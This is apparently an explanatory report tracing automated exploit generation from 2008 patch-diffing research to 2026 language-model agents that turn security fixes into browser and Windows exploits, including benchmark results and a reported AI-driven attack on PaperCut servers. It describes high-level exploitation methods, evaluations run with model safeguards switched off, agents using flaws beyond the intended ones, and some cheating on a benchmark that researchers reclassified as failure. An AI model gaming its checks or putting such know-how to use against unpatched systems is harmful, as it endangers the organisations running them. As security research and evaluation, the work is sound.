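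Many flaws have a standard fix. A programmer could replace every unlimited copy in the message program with a limited one, without finding out which copies a stranger can reach. Something similar happened in the AI Cyber Challenge, where one program contained the same overflow in five places. Three systems patched instances they had no proof for, in some cases because they recognised the pattern and repaired all five together. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of work in repair and hardening, which it describes as aiming to close known weaknesses and prevent whole classes of future ones.

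Developers can also move a program to a memory-safe language such as Java or Rust. In ordinary code, these languages check each access to a buffer, so the 24-character message would cause an error instead of overwriting adjacent memory, and developers don't need to know where the old overflows were. But rewriting a large program takes far too long for an urgent flaw, and it removes only one family of mistakes. The AI Cyber Challenge included 23 planted flaws in Java programs, and 60 of Iranmanesh and colleagues' 101 flaws are in Java projects. Many flaws in Java programs involve opening the wrong file or accepting input the program should reject, which memory checks don't prevent.

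The simplest repair is to remove the risky feature, if users can do without it. The maintainers only have to confirm that the feature is gone, without needing to understand the flaw. Some planted flaws in the contest were backdoors that a system could delete because no legitimate user wanted them, but most vulnerable code does something useful.

A repairer can often write a good patch without a trigger, especially with a precise report or a familiar pattern. But if the patch keeps the feature under attack, someone has to run a particular attack to show that it no longer works. In the experiments with backporting and single-pass repair, the researchers used triggers to find out which patches worked.

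### Where repair and attack part

Repairing a memory error and exploiting it usually require different work once a crash has shown that the flaw is real. The attacker still has substantial work to do at that point. Wijayadi and colleagues' best agent triggered far more flaws than it could exploit.

With other flaws, triggering the flaw is the whole attack. Zhang, Ji and colleagues use the example of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where one user could delete another user's project because the code did not check who was allowed to. The repair adds that check, and to test it, someone has to attempt a forbidden deletion and see the program refuse it. The repairer does this on a test copy. To use the same steps as an attack, someone would only need to find a live system that still has the flaw and an account on it.

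A coding assistant that produced PoCs but refused to write exploits would therefore hold back most of the work needed to attack a browser's memory, but almost none of the work needed to exploit a missing permission check.

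## Automatic exploit generation before language models

In spring 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and two colleagues presented *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their software compared a Windows program with its patched version and worked out an input that triggered the flaw in the unpatched version, usually within a few minutes. Analysts had been doing this by hand for years, but the researchers knew of no earlier published work that automated it. They concluded that Microsoft would have to rethink how it distributed patches.

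### A new check as a description of bad inputs

The researchers considered a program P and its patched version P′, and assumed that nobody had disclosed what the patch was for. The task was to produce an input that makes P do something unsafe but that P′ handles safely.

The method works because programmers usually repair a flaw of this kind by adding the missing check. Like the length check in the message program, the new check shows where the flaw is and which inputs are dangerous, so an input that fails it will probably trigger the flaw in the old version.

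In a real program, an input must meet many other conditions before it reaches the new check. To find such an input, the researchers used a constraint solver, which is software that searches for values that satisfy every condition in a list. They translated the program's instructions into a list of conditions, added the condition that the input must fail the new check, and gave the list to the solver. The solver either returned an input, showed that none existed on the routes through the program that the list covered, or ran out of time or memory.

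Success depended on which routes the list covered. A list that covers only the route taken by one harmless sample input is short and quick to solve, but it may be impossible to fail the check on that route. Covering every route can make the list too large for the solver. Of the five flaws the researchers tried, the single route worked for three and the full set of routes for two. A hybrid, which followed the sample's route part of the way and then considered every continuation, worked for four.

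The software then ran the old program on each proposed input while a monitor checked for memory misuse. This check addresses an objection in Joe Buck's comment on the blog post *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* (Schneier, 2008). Buck imagined a patch that reduces the number of copies a user may make of a song from four to three, and expected the tool to report a request for four copies as an exploit. The tool might well propose that request, but the monitor would reject it because making a fourth copy doesn't misuse memory.

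### Five Microsoft flaws

The researchers tested the method on five flaws that Microsoft had already patched. The times below include the time spent comparing the patched and unpatched versions, and are for the fastest of the three ways of choosing routes.

| Program | Flaw | Effect of the generated input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows component used by Internet Explorer | A calculation overflows, so the program reserves too little memory | Crashed the browser | 6 min 18 s |
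| Filter in Microsoft's web server | The filter misses some requests for protected folders | Read protected files | 28 s |
| Windows network component (IGMP) | Invalid options cause an endless loop | Froze the machine | 3 min 6 s |
| Windows graphics engine (GDI) | A calculation overflows while loading an image | Caused a denial of service | 1 min 59 s |
| PNG image reader | An image with too many transparency values overflows a buffer | Crashed the program | 2 min 11 s |

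Comparing the versions took 372 of the 378 seconds in the Internet Explorer case. The times cover only the check that turned out to matter, although a patch may contain many irrelevant changes. Brumley and colleagues justified this by assuming that an attacker with many hijacked computers could try all the changes at once. They knew of no public exploit for the web server, network or PNG flaws.

The researchers did not claim that the method works for every patch. If a maintainer fixes an overflow by enlarging the buffer, the patch adds no check to learn from. A patch with several new checks can also defeat the method if an input has to fail a particular combination of them. The monitor recognised only memory errors, so they had to confirm the web server and network results by hand.

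### The dispute over the word "exploit"

Brumley and colleagues define an exploit as any input that makes a program break a *safety policy*, a rule about what the program must never do, such as letting a user's input overwrite the program's record of where to go next. They chose a broad definition because the flaw determines which attacks are possible, and someone starting from an unexplained patch doesn't yet know what the flaw is. Under this definition, an input that only crashes a program can count as an exploit, although most security practitioners would call it a proof of concept.

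The definition is also broad for libraries, which are shared components that other programs call. Most of Microsoft's security updates in 2006 (84%) changed libraries. The researchers count a set of values passed to a library function as an exploit, even if an attacker would still have to find a way to deliver those values from outside.

The researchers claimed in their summary, which Schneier reproduced, that attackers had a reasonable chance of producing a "working exploit within seconds". Errata Security objected in a post that the paper's exploits were not working exploits. It counted five steps between a patch and a finished attack, and argued that the paper had automated only one, the search for a trigger, and only in certain cases. It added that this step rarely took a person more than a couple of minutes.

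Halvar Flake, whose earlier work on comparing program files the paper cites, made the same objection in *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008). Flake called the work impressive but said that it triggers vulnerabilities and does not exploit them, and refused to call a crash a "compromise". Flake also considered the five flaws extremely simple. Flake thought the method would work only if the route from a known input to the flaw was fairly simple, the solver could handle the resulting conditions, and the flaw could be triggered without first putting the program into a complicated state.

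The critics were right about the three memory flaws, for which the tool's initial outputs caused crashes or other denials of service. The researchers later took control of the programs, but they had to specify which memory to overwrite and repeat each attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the attack required. A reader of Flake's post described this as "a bit further along than just a crash".

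They were less fair about the other two. The input for the web server read files the server was supposed to protect, which is the whole attack for a flaw of that kind. Freezing a machine over the network is also a complete attack if the attacker wants to disable it. When the tool started from a recorded web page or network message, its output was a variation on something the program already accepted. The tool had therefore also done part of the work of getting a well-formed input to the faulty function, which Errata Security counted as a separate step.

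The two sides therefore largely agreed on what the tool did, and both accepted that patches reveal flaws and that attackers can act on them quickly. Errata Security told readers that the paper should not make them more scared, but that they "should already be very scared". The two sides disagreed about how much time the automation would save an attacker. The critics had the better case, because the steps that took people days were still manual.

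### Patches that arrive at different times

Microsoft sent out patches gradually to avoid a surge in traffic. Brumley and colleagues cited a study in which it took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch. The Slammer worm had shown that an attack can reach most vulnerable machines within minutes, so Brumley and colleagues argued that whoever received a patch first could use it to attack most of the other computers before they had a chance to download it. They added that anyone who has a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit", since defenders should assume that attackers are capable.

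The experiments do not fully support the comparison with Slammer. A worm has to take control of each machine to spread from it, and none of the five inputs did that without further work by the researchers. In *More on automated exploit generation*, a note for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, Clausing (2008) called the result significant but the hype "over the top".

Brumley and colleagues considered three remedies, and saw problems with each.

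Microsoft could obfuscate its patches by burying the important change among many others. The researchers thought this would easily defeat their tool, but might not defeat one that compared what programs did instead of how their instructions looked. Obfuscation might also slow the software down. Flake was more hostile to the idea than Errata Security was. He pointed out that users could no longer check a patch for a backdoor, that Microsoft would struggle to debug its own programs, and that nobody would know when attackers had learned to undo the obfuscation.

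Microsoft could distribute an encrypted patch over a day or more, then release a short key to everyone at nearly the same time. Offline computers would still miss the key, and users would have to wait for a patch already on their machines. The researchers left open what Microsoft should do if some attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Flake doubted that downloading was the main delay. Bambenek (2008), in *Defenses Against Automated Patch-Based Exploit Generation*, blamed the delay on reboots. Most patches took effect only after a reboot, and businesses postponed reboots because they interrupt work.

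The third remedy was to deliver patches faster by having users' computers pass them to one another. Flake did not object to faster delivery, but the researchers were unsure that it would be fast enough, and it would not help offline machines.

Bambenek's own suggestions dealt with the delay after the download. They included patches that need no restart, temporary workarounds, and central systems that let a company change settings on all its machines at once. Bambenek warned that an attacker who took over such a system would control the entire organisation.

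Criminals also had less reason to build such a tool than the headlines suggested. Ollmann (2008) observed in a blog post that exploits fetched high prices within hours of a patch and almost nothing a day or two later. Speed therefore mattered, but skilled people were already writing reliable exploits by hand fast enough for their employers. A dependable generator would take a lot of effort to build, and more to maintain whenever software makers changed their patches. Ollmann expected such a tool to have little effect on the overall threat.

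### From crashes to control

Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University next tried to automate the step that the critics had found missing. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, with Brumley as a co-author, did not use patches at all. Their system took a program's source code, searched it for a flaw and tried to write an input that gave the attacker a command prompt. An input now counted as an exploit only if it both misused memory and redirected the program to the attacker's instructions. They also conceded that the 2008 paper had speculated about gaining this kind of control without demonstrating it. (Brumley's 2026 benchmark, ExploitBench, goes further and grades the stages in between.)

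The system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, including two for flaws that nobody had reported. Generating an exploit took just under two minutes on average and 21 minutes at most. Ten exploits needed no human hints. For five others the researchers had to specify how the input should begin, and for the last they supplied an almost complete request. They did not consider two common defences, address randomisation and the rule that stops a computer from running data as code.

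By early 2013 the group had a successor called Mayhem, which needed only the compiled program. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the group's review of its own work, describes feeding crude test inputs to 1,168 Debian Linux programs. The tests exposed 52 distinct bugs. Only five of these could give an attacker control, and Mayhem exploited four of them, each in under half a minute. It failed on the fifth because one unnecessary condition overwhelmed the solver. When the researchers removed the condition, Mayhem finished in less than five seconds.

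The review makes more modest claims than the earlier papers. It describes the research as "in its infancy" and says that the tools could handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not deep flaws in a program like Internet Explorer. Related work had automated a way around both of the defences that the 2011 system ignored, but it worked only if part of the program stayed at a predictable address. The review also acknowledges that the meaning of "exploit" depends on who is using the term. A company might mean only taking control, while an intelligence agency might include information leaks and a safety board might include crashes of critical services.

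DARPA then turned automated attack and repair into a public contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page, and seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, nine years before the final of the agency's AI Cyber Challenge. The seven competed without human help for nearly $4 million in prizes. The format came from hacking tournaments in which experts look for flaws in software and write patches, so each system had to do both.

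The winner, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, was also called Mayhem. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play against people in the tournament at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The organisers had to adopt the machine contest's format so that Mayhem could take part. It finished last, though at times it led some of the human teams.

### Why these systems stalled

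Sean Heelan, who had built an exploit generator for a 2009 master's thesis, thought the Carnegie Mellon group was overselling its results. In a 2011 blog post, Heelan wrote that the 2008 paper had led people to predict that attackers would produce exploits at the push of a button, and that this had not happened. The group claimed in its 2011 paper to overturn the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to find and exploit new flaws. Heelan answered that beginners on a training course could learn to write exploits as good as the generated ones in a couple of days.

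Later, Heelan's doctoral thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, traced the problem to a design these systems shared, up to and including the Cyber Grand Challenge entrants. Each system found an input that crashed the program, then tried to turn that input into an exploit in a single step, usually by using a solver to rewrite parts of it. A person writing an exploit for a complex program normally treats the crash as a starting point and often discards most of the original input. The finished exploit may be a small program with several stages, and triggering the flaw is only one part of it.

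The single-step design suited simple overflows on the stack, a region of memory with a predictable layout where a program stores the addresses it returns to after function calls. Programs also take memory as needed from the *heap*, where what sits next to a buffer depends on what the program did earlier. An attacker usually has to influence that arrangement, and the input that causes the crash contains little information about how to do so. A more powerful solver would not help, because a solver works only with the conditions it is given.

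The 2011 paper called an extension to heap overflows "straight-forward". Heelan thought this showed ignorance of how people had been writing such exploits for years. The group's later review lists heap overflows on modern operating systems among the difficult challenges, which is much closer to Heelan's view.

When Heelan surveyed the field in 2016, nearly all the systems still targeted stack overflows. Heelan found none that dealt with address randomisation, and none aimed at browsers or the kernel, the core of an operating system. All of them also tried to automate the whole process, instead of automating only the parts that software could manage and leaving the rest to a person.

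Heelan's own systems, published from 2018 onwards, split the work into stages. They relied mostly on guided trial and error, which works better on small tasks because the software can measure its progress. One of them, Gollum, could assume that a difficult stage was solved, check whether an exploit would then be possible, and return to that stage only if so. Heelan tested it on ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters. The research did not attempt to bypass address randomisation or exploit kernels. A person could take over any stage the software could not complete, and Heelan expected practical tools to keep working that way.

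## Experiments with language models that turn patches into exploits

Heelan expected that a person would still have to take over whenever the software got stuck. In 2026, agents built on language models turned published fixes into working exploits without human intervention, first against parts of a browser and later against complete releases of Firefox. The tests gave the agents very different amounts of help, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was given at the start.

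### Starting from a description

In 2024 Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 one-day flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%), but only one when it didn't have the descriptions. Critics objected that the set was tiny, that many of the flaws were simple mistakes in web software, and that the agent could search the web, where exploits for some of them were already available. The last objection is the most serious, because a description also tells an agent what to search for, so the gap between 13 and one may partly reflect how well GPT-4 could find existing exploits online.

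Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a system of AI agents called CVE-Genie and tried it on a much larger set of 841 flaws. The agents start from a flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue and collect the source code, the patch and any advisories. They then rebuild the vulnerable program and write both an exploit and the program that checks whether it worked, while other agents review the work.

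CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of the flaws (51%), in 22 programming languages, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In earlier work that the researchers cite, 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, roughly ten hours per flaw. The division of labour mattered a lot, since OpenAI's o3, working alone, could not complete the whole process for any of the flaws.

It is hard to tell how much the patches contributed. CVE-Genie used whatever the catalogue entry linked to, and if an advisory contained a proof of concept, as in the researchers' running example, the agents worked from that. The researchers also count any input that reliably triggers a flaw as an exploit, and in the running example the input only makes a Python library fail. Neither point matters much for their aim of building collections of reproducible flaws to test defensive tools.

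CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, measures only whether an agent can trigger a flaw. In the standard task, the agent gets the vulnerable code and a description. The agent tested in the original experiments triggered more flaws when it also had the patch. But agents were still weak at the task, and Lee and Brumley put the top score at 20%. By August 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The best models now solve most of CyberGym, so their scores are no longer very useful for telling which is better. The old comparison of results with and without the patch is also a poor guide to how much a patch helps a current model.

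### Starting from the patch alone

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) removed most of this help. Its system receives only the identifier of one security fix to the Linux kernel. The system builds the kernel as it was just before the fix and starts it on a virtual machine. An agent then reads the code, writes programs that might trigger the flaw, runs them and inspects the result with a debugger. The researchers blocked internet access so that the agent could not find a published exploit.

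The researchers took their 100 flaws from a Google programme that pays people for exploiting the Linux kernel. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of them in a single run. A second run, followed by repeated attempts at the remaining failures, brought the total to 64. Attempts, including failed ones, cost $4 and took 19 minutes on average, although the researchers allowed ten hours.

At first, any kernel crash counted as a success, because software has trouble deciding whether two kernel crashes have the same cause. The researchers then checked by hand that the agent had triggered the right flaw in each of the model's successful cases, and reclassified cheating as failure. The success rate stayed above 50% for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so memorization does not explain the result.

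The kernel had been a hard target until then. Only one team solved the kernel challenge in the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, and the organisers left the kernel out of the final. However, Pu and colleagues chose flaws that somebody had already exploited, which excludes the many reported bugs that nobody can trigger. They also used a kernel build that reports memory errors at once, and their experiment went only as far as triggering a crash.

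### ExploitBench and the steps after the crash

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure how far an agent gets after the crash. It uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with V8's usual protections switched on. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code from just before the fix, the patch, a short description, working copies of V8 and standard debugging tools. The agent does not receive a separate PoC, but many of the patches contain a regression test that already achieves one of the basic capabilities, and Lee and Brumley chose to keep these tests.

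Each run lasts at most 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A limit on time or money would have penalised models whose providers are slow or expensive. Every model gets three runs at each flaw, and the benchmark counts any capability the model demonstrates in at least one run.

An automated grader checks the results, without judgment from a person or language model. To check whether an agent has triggered a flaw, the grader runs the agent's program on the vulnerable and repaired versions of V8 and compares the results. To check whether the agent can read memory, the grader hides a random number there and tests whether the program returns it. For the top capability, running code of the attacker's choice, the program has to carry out a harmless action with a random label that the grader has just picked. The grader runs these checks three times, with memory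 arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed. Agents submitted 429 programs with fixed memory addresses written into them, and none earned credit.

The results for six of the nine models show where they stopped. Each figure is a number of flaws out of 41.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained a limited hold inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran code of its choice | Average cost per run |
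|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Mythos Preview was a research model that Anthropic had not released publicly. The public models could mostly reach the flaw and often trigger it, but the sandbox stopped nearly all of them. GPT-5.5, running inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced a complete exploit for one flaw at a cost of $17.80.

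Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic give a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 flaws instead of 18, because they include a second set of runs. In those runs, the software around the model told it when its turns were running out and urged it to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview's count in the second set alone was 16. These messages helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5.5 rose from 13 flaws to 22 at the stage just after triggering, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, so a score depends partly on the software around the model.

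More turns probably would not have helped the weaker models. Their failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, and the researchers concluded that the models were limited by their reasoning rather than by the number of turns.

Memory is harder to rule out, because the flaws are public and people have published accounts of some of the exploits. Lee and Brumley say that the grader does not reward copying, but they do not claim that no model remembered anything. One case is difficult to explain by memory. Lee and the person who wrote the original exploit for one flaw had privately discussed another way to attack it and dismissed it as too complicated. Mythos Preview made that approach work almost every time, whereas the published exploits depended on luck. Lee knew of no public account of the technique.

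Anthropic tested its own models, but it gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Other organisations can also run the benchmark. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used it in assessing GLM-5.2 and judged that model's overall hacking ability to be similar to Claude Opus 4.6's.

The top score on ExploitBench corresponds roughly to controlling one browser tab. An attacker would still have to escape the tab, do something useful and avoid detection. The agents also attacked a known version of V8. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as the success rate of real attacks.

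### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly and cheaply Anthropic's models could get from a patch to an exploit. The 18 Firefox patches they used all repaired SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine. Each model received the patch and two test builds of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after. It had a command line and a text editor but no internet access. Because the researchers had removed the regression tests from the patches, the models had to work out how to trigger each flaw.

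A PoC counted only if it crashed the old build and not the repaired one. With three attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes, but needed roughly three hours for the last.

A model can succeed in one of three attempts by luck, so the researchers also ran the best three models 50 times on every flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

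The researchers then asked the models for exploits, starting each attempt with a PoC from the first stage. A successful exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the JavaScript code should not have been able to reach, and fail on the repaired build. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other models wrote none.

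If Mythos Preview had started when Mozilla published the relevant fix, it would have produced the first exploit about 18 days before the repaired Firefox came out. This is a hypothetical calculation, since every fix in the study had already been public for at least 90 days.

The target was also much smaller than Firefox. The researchers ran only the JavaScript engine, from a command line, because that made the exploits easier to verify. In the full browser, the engine runs inside a restricted process. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a complete attack needs one exploit to take over that process and another to escape from it. The eight exploits correspond to the first step.

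The Windows test used the whole operating system, but the models had no source code. Xiao and colleagues picked 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. For each flaw, the models received the program file before and after the patch, a list of the functions that differed, public function names, an automatic reconstruction of the old source code, and Microsoft's advisory. The models worked on a running copy of Windows Server, as a user with few privileges.

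To check for a crash, the graders rebuilt the model's program and ran it on a fresh machine. For a full exploit, they checked whether the ordinary user had gained SYSTEM privileges, which give complete control of the machine. A language model then examined each result to rule out cheating and confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw.

Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total, or about $120 each on average. It gained full control through eight, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, roughly 16 times the cost of a crash. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows through 15 of the flaws and came close to full control in several attempts, but never gained it.

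Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these, and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft calibrates these ratings to human researchers.

All the Windows flaws were local, so an attacker would first need a way to run programs on the machine. The researchers had also set up Windows to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory error, which makes a flaw much easier to recognise.

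The study's results don't fully support its conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in a single afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialist knowledge. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each test, the Windows exploits cost $15,700, and the Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. Specialists had built and tuned the test environment. The public could not use Mythos Preview, and the researchers had switched off the safeguards on the publicly available models.

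Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was selling the models and had cited their skill at writing exploits as a reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview. Confirmation from someone else would therefore be useful. ExploitBench comes fairly close to providing it, with checks by outsiders and a similar gap between Mythos Preview and the public models.

### An open-weight model against six Firefox releases

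Four months later, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, an independent research group, ran a test much closer to a real attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, they used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in August. On ExploitBench, its predecessor GLM-5.1 had barely got beyond crashes in May, but GLM-5.3 came behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests in August, according to Axios. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had already reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself.

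The Epoch researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report on the study, they gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and then did not intervene. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise the security fixes itself, pick the useful ones and decide how to combine them.

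An attempt succeeded if the model built a web page that, upon loading, read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October (three major releases and a small update to each). The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. None of the providers' safeguards intervened.

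Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary experiments and a realistic offline test environment. A newcomer would have to pay some of that larger sum, though perhaps only a small part, since a criminal has less need for a careful test environment. Anyone who already has a working setup can attack the next release for about $1,000.

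A patch alone did not reveal enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 worked out a memory flaw from an upcoming fix and used it to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file, so it had to add further stages. Every successful attack on the newest versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found from scratch in every attempt. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

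The six successes are weaker evidence than six unrelated ones would be, because several depended on the same unpublished flaw and the versions were only weeks apart. KIberblick adds that nobody knows whether a similar attack would work on Firefox 159.0. The researchers expect the repair to make such an attack at least substantially harder.

The same approach failed against Chrome, at a cost of about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Their caution is reasonable, but the failure is still evidence against generalizing from the Firefox result, since an attacker with the same model and a similar budget would have gained nothing by targeting Chrome.

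Even so, several objections to the earlier experiments don't apply to this one. The target was a complete, current browser with its protections on. The testers used a model that they had not built and that anyone could download. Nobody told the model which changes were security fixes. The experiment still did not include delivering the attack to real users.

### What came from the patch and what came from the model

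ExploitBench is the best evidence for separating what the patch contributes from what the model contributes. Every model received the same patches, so the patches cannot account for differences between the models' results. All nine models reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, even those that cost less than a dollar per run. Lee and Brumley regard this stage as mostly a matter of reading the patch. The models diverged in later stages, and by the last, one could use 18 of the flaws to run its own code, while the others could not do so with any.

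The results of Xiao and colleagues follow the same pattern. Mythos Preview turned eight of its 14 Firefox PoCs into exploits (57%), while Opus 4.8 did so with two of 11 (18%). On Windows, the two models triggered similar numbers of flaws. Opus 4.8 progressed beyond a crash in several attempts, but only Mythos Preview completed an exploit. A patch evidently helps a great deal with locating a flaw and somewhat with triggering it, but gaining control afterwards depends mainly on the model.

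Neither of these studies ran one model on the same flaws with and without the patch, so neither measured how much the patch helps. Two benchmarks that tested GPT-5.5 inside Codex on flaws in V8 allow a rough comparison. The model triggered 48% of the flaws on SEC-bench Pro, which withholds the location of the root cause, and 31 of 41 (76%) on ExploitBench, which supplies the patch. The flaws differ, and ExploitBench counts the best of three runs, so the true effect of the patch could be much smaller than 28 percentage points. But the SEC-bench Pro result alone shows that a strong model can often trigger a flaw without the patch.

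Agents also used flaws that their instructions did not mention. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took control in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of these it used a flaw other than the intended one. The testers had switched some defences off and given it a PoC for the intended flaw, so it found other flaws despite having an easier route. GLM-5.3's second Firefox flaw is more worrying because the defences were on and the flaw was new.

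A hint about a flaw may partly substitute for a patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit well before the public patch, when the developer knew only roughly what the flaw was. This is one person's experience, with no count of failed attempts or of hints that produced no exploit, but it is consistent with the SEC-bench Pro result.

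The cost per exploit leaves out most of the human work. People built each test environment, chose the tools, wrote the instructions and decided what counted as success. In every study except Epoch's, they also picked out the security fix. This saved the models real work, though GLM-5.3 found enough fixes by itself to attack every Firefox release it tried.

GLM-5.3 found the second Firefox flaw without a fix to study, which complicates the usual view that a patch is what makes an attack possible. Given enough time, the model might have found the first flaw the same way. For a model that capable, a patch mainly shortens the search for a flaw.

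## Attacks on systems that have not yet been updated

Attackers worked from published fixes long before language models could help them. Xiao and colleagues say that turning a fix into an exploit used to take several weeks. The WannaCry worm spread in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. In 2020 Mandiant, a security firm that Google now owns, analysed 25 n-days and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

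The famous WannaCry and Citrix Bleed cases are poor measures of how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. WannaCry's makers used an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had posted it online a month after the patch. Attackers were exploiting Citrix Bleed before Citrix had a fix. In 2008, Errata Security already expected next-day exploits for major flaws, so skilled people could evidently work fast when a flaw was worth the trouble. Most n-days probably stayed unexploited for weeks because so few people had these skills, and AI might end that shortage.

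### The PaperCut campaign

The fullest record of AI agents attacking recently patched software comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers. On 27 August 2026, the makers of PaperCut, a program that schools and businesses use to manage printing, published an advisory about two flaws that together let a stranger take over the print server. Someone was already exploiting the flaws when the emergency patches came out, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

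A different campaign began the following Monday. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, since early July because of attacks on other products, and could reconstruct the work almost minute by minute. The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC, and within about 70 minutes had downloaded the old and new versions of PaperCut and compared them. The attacker first broke into a real organisation, in Australia, just under four hours after starting, and controlled its whole network a little over two hours later.

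The main campaign started on Tuesday morning. It reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By Wednesday afternoon the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries, nearly half of them in education. GreyNoise could name 395 of the victim organisations. The attacker collected login details from 280 systems but gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker did not follow up on many of the break-ins.

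GreyNoise observed the AI directly. Hundreds of agents did the work, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A person was still in charge, and at one point had to give permission to continue. The attacker also supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid, left over from earlier campaigns, but the agents broke into 20 systems in eight of those countries, including nine systems in South Africa and one in China. GreyNoise doesn't know why, but the free database that the attacker used to match addresses to countries may have been wrong in places.

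The patch's contribution is less clear. The attacker also began by searching for published exploits, and outside researchers had used language models to build working ones within a day of the advisory, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. Comparing the versions may have produced the exploit, or it may only have helped the attacker adapt someone else's.

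GreyNoise concludes that language models let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That is plausible, but there is no similar campaign by the same attacker without AI for comparison, and WannaCry spread around the world in a day without AI. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on an investigation of PaperCut attacks on more than 500 systems, makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. Blackpoint found no new technique and judges that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to develop the exploit, fix its bugs and keep track of hundreds of targets.

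### Other cases from 2026

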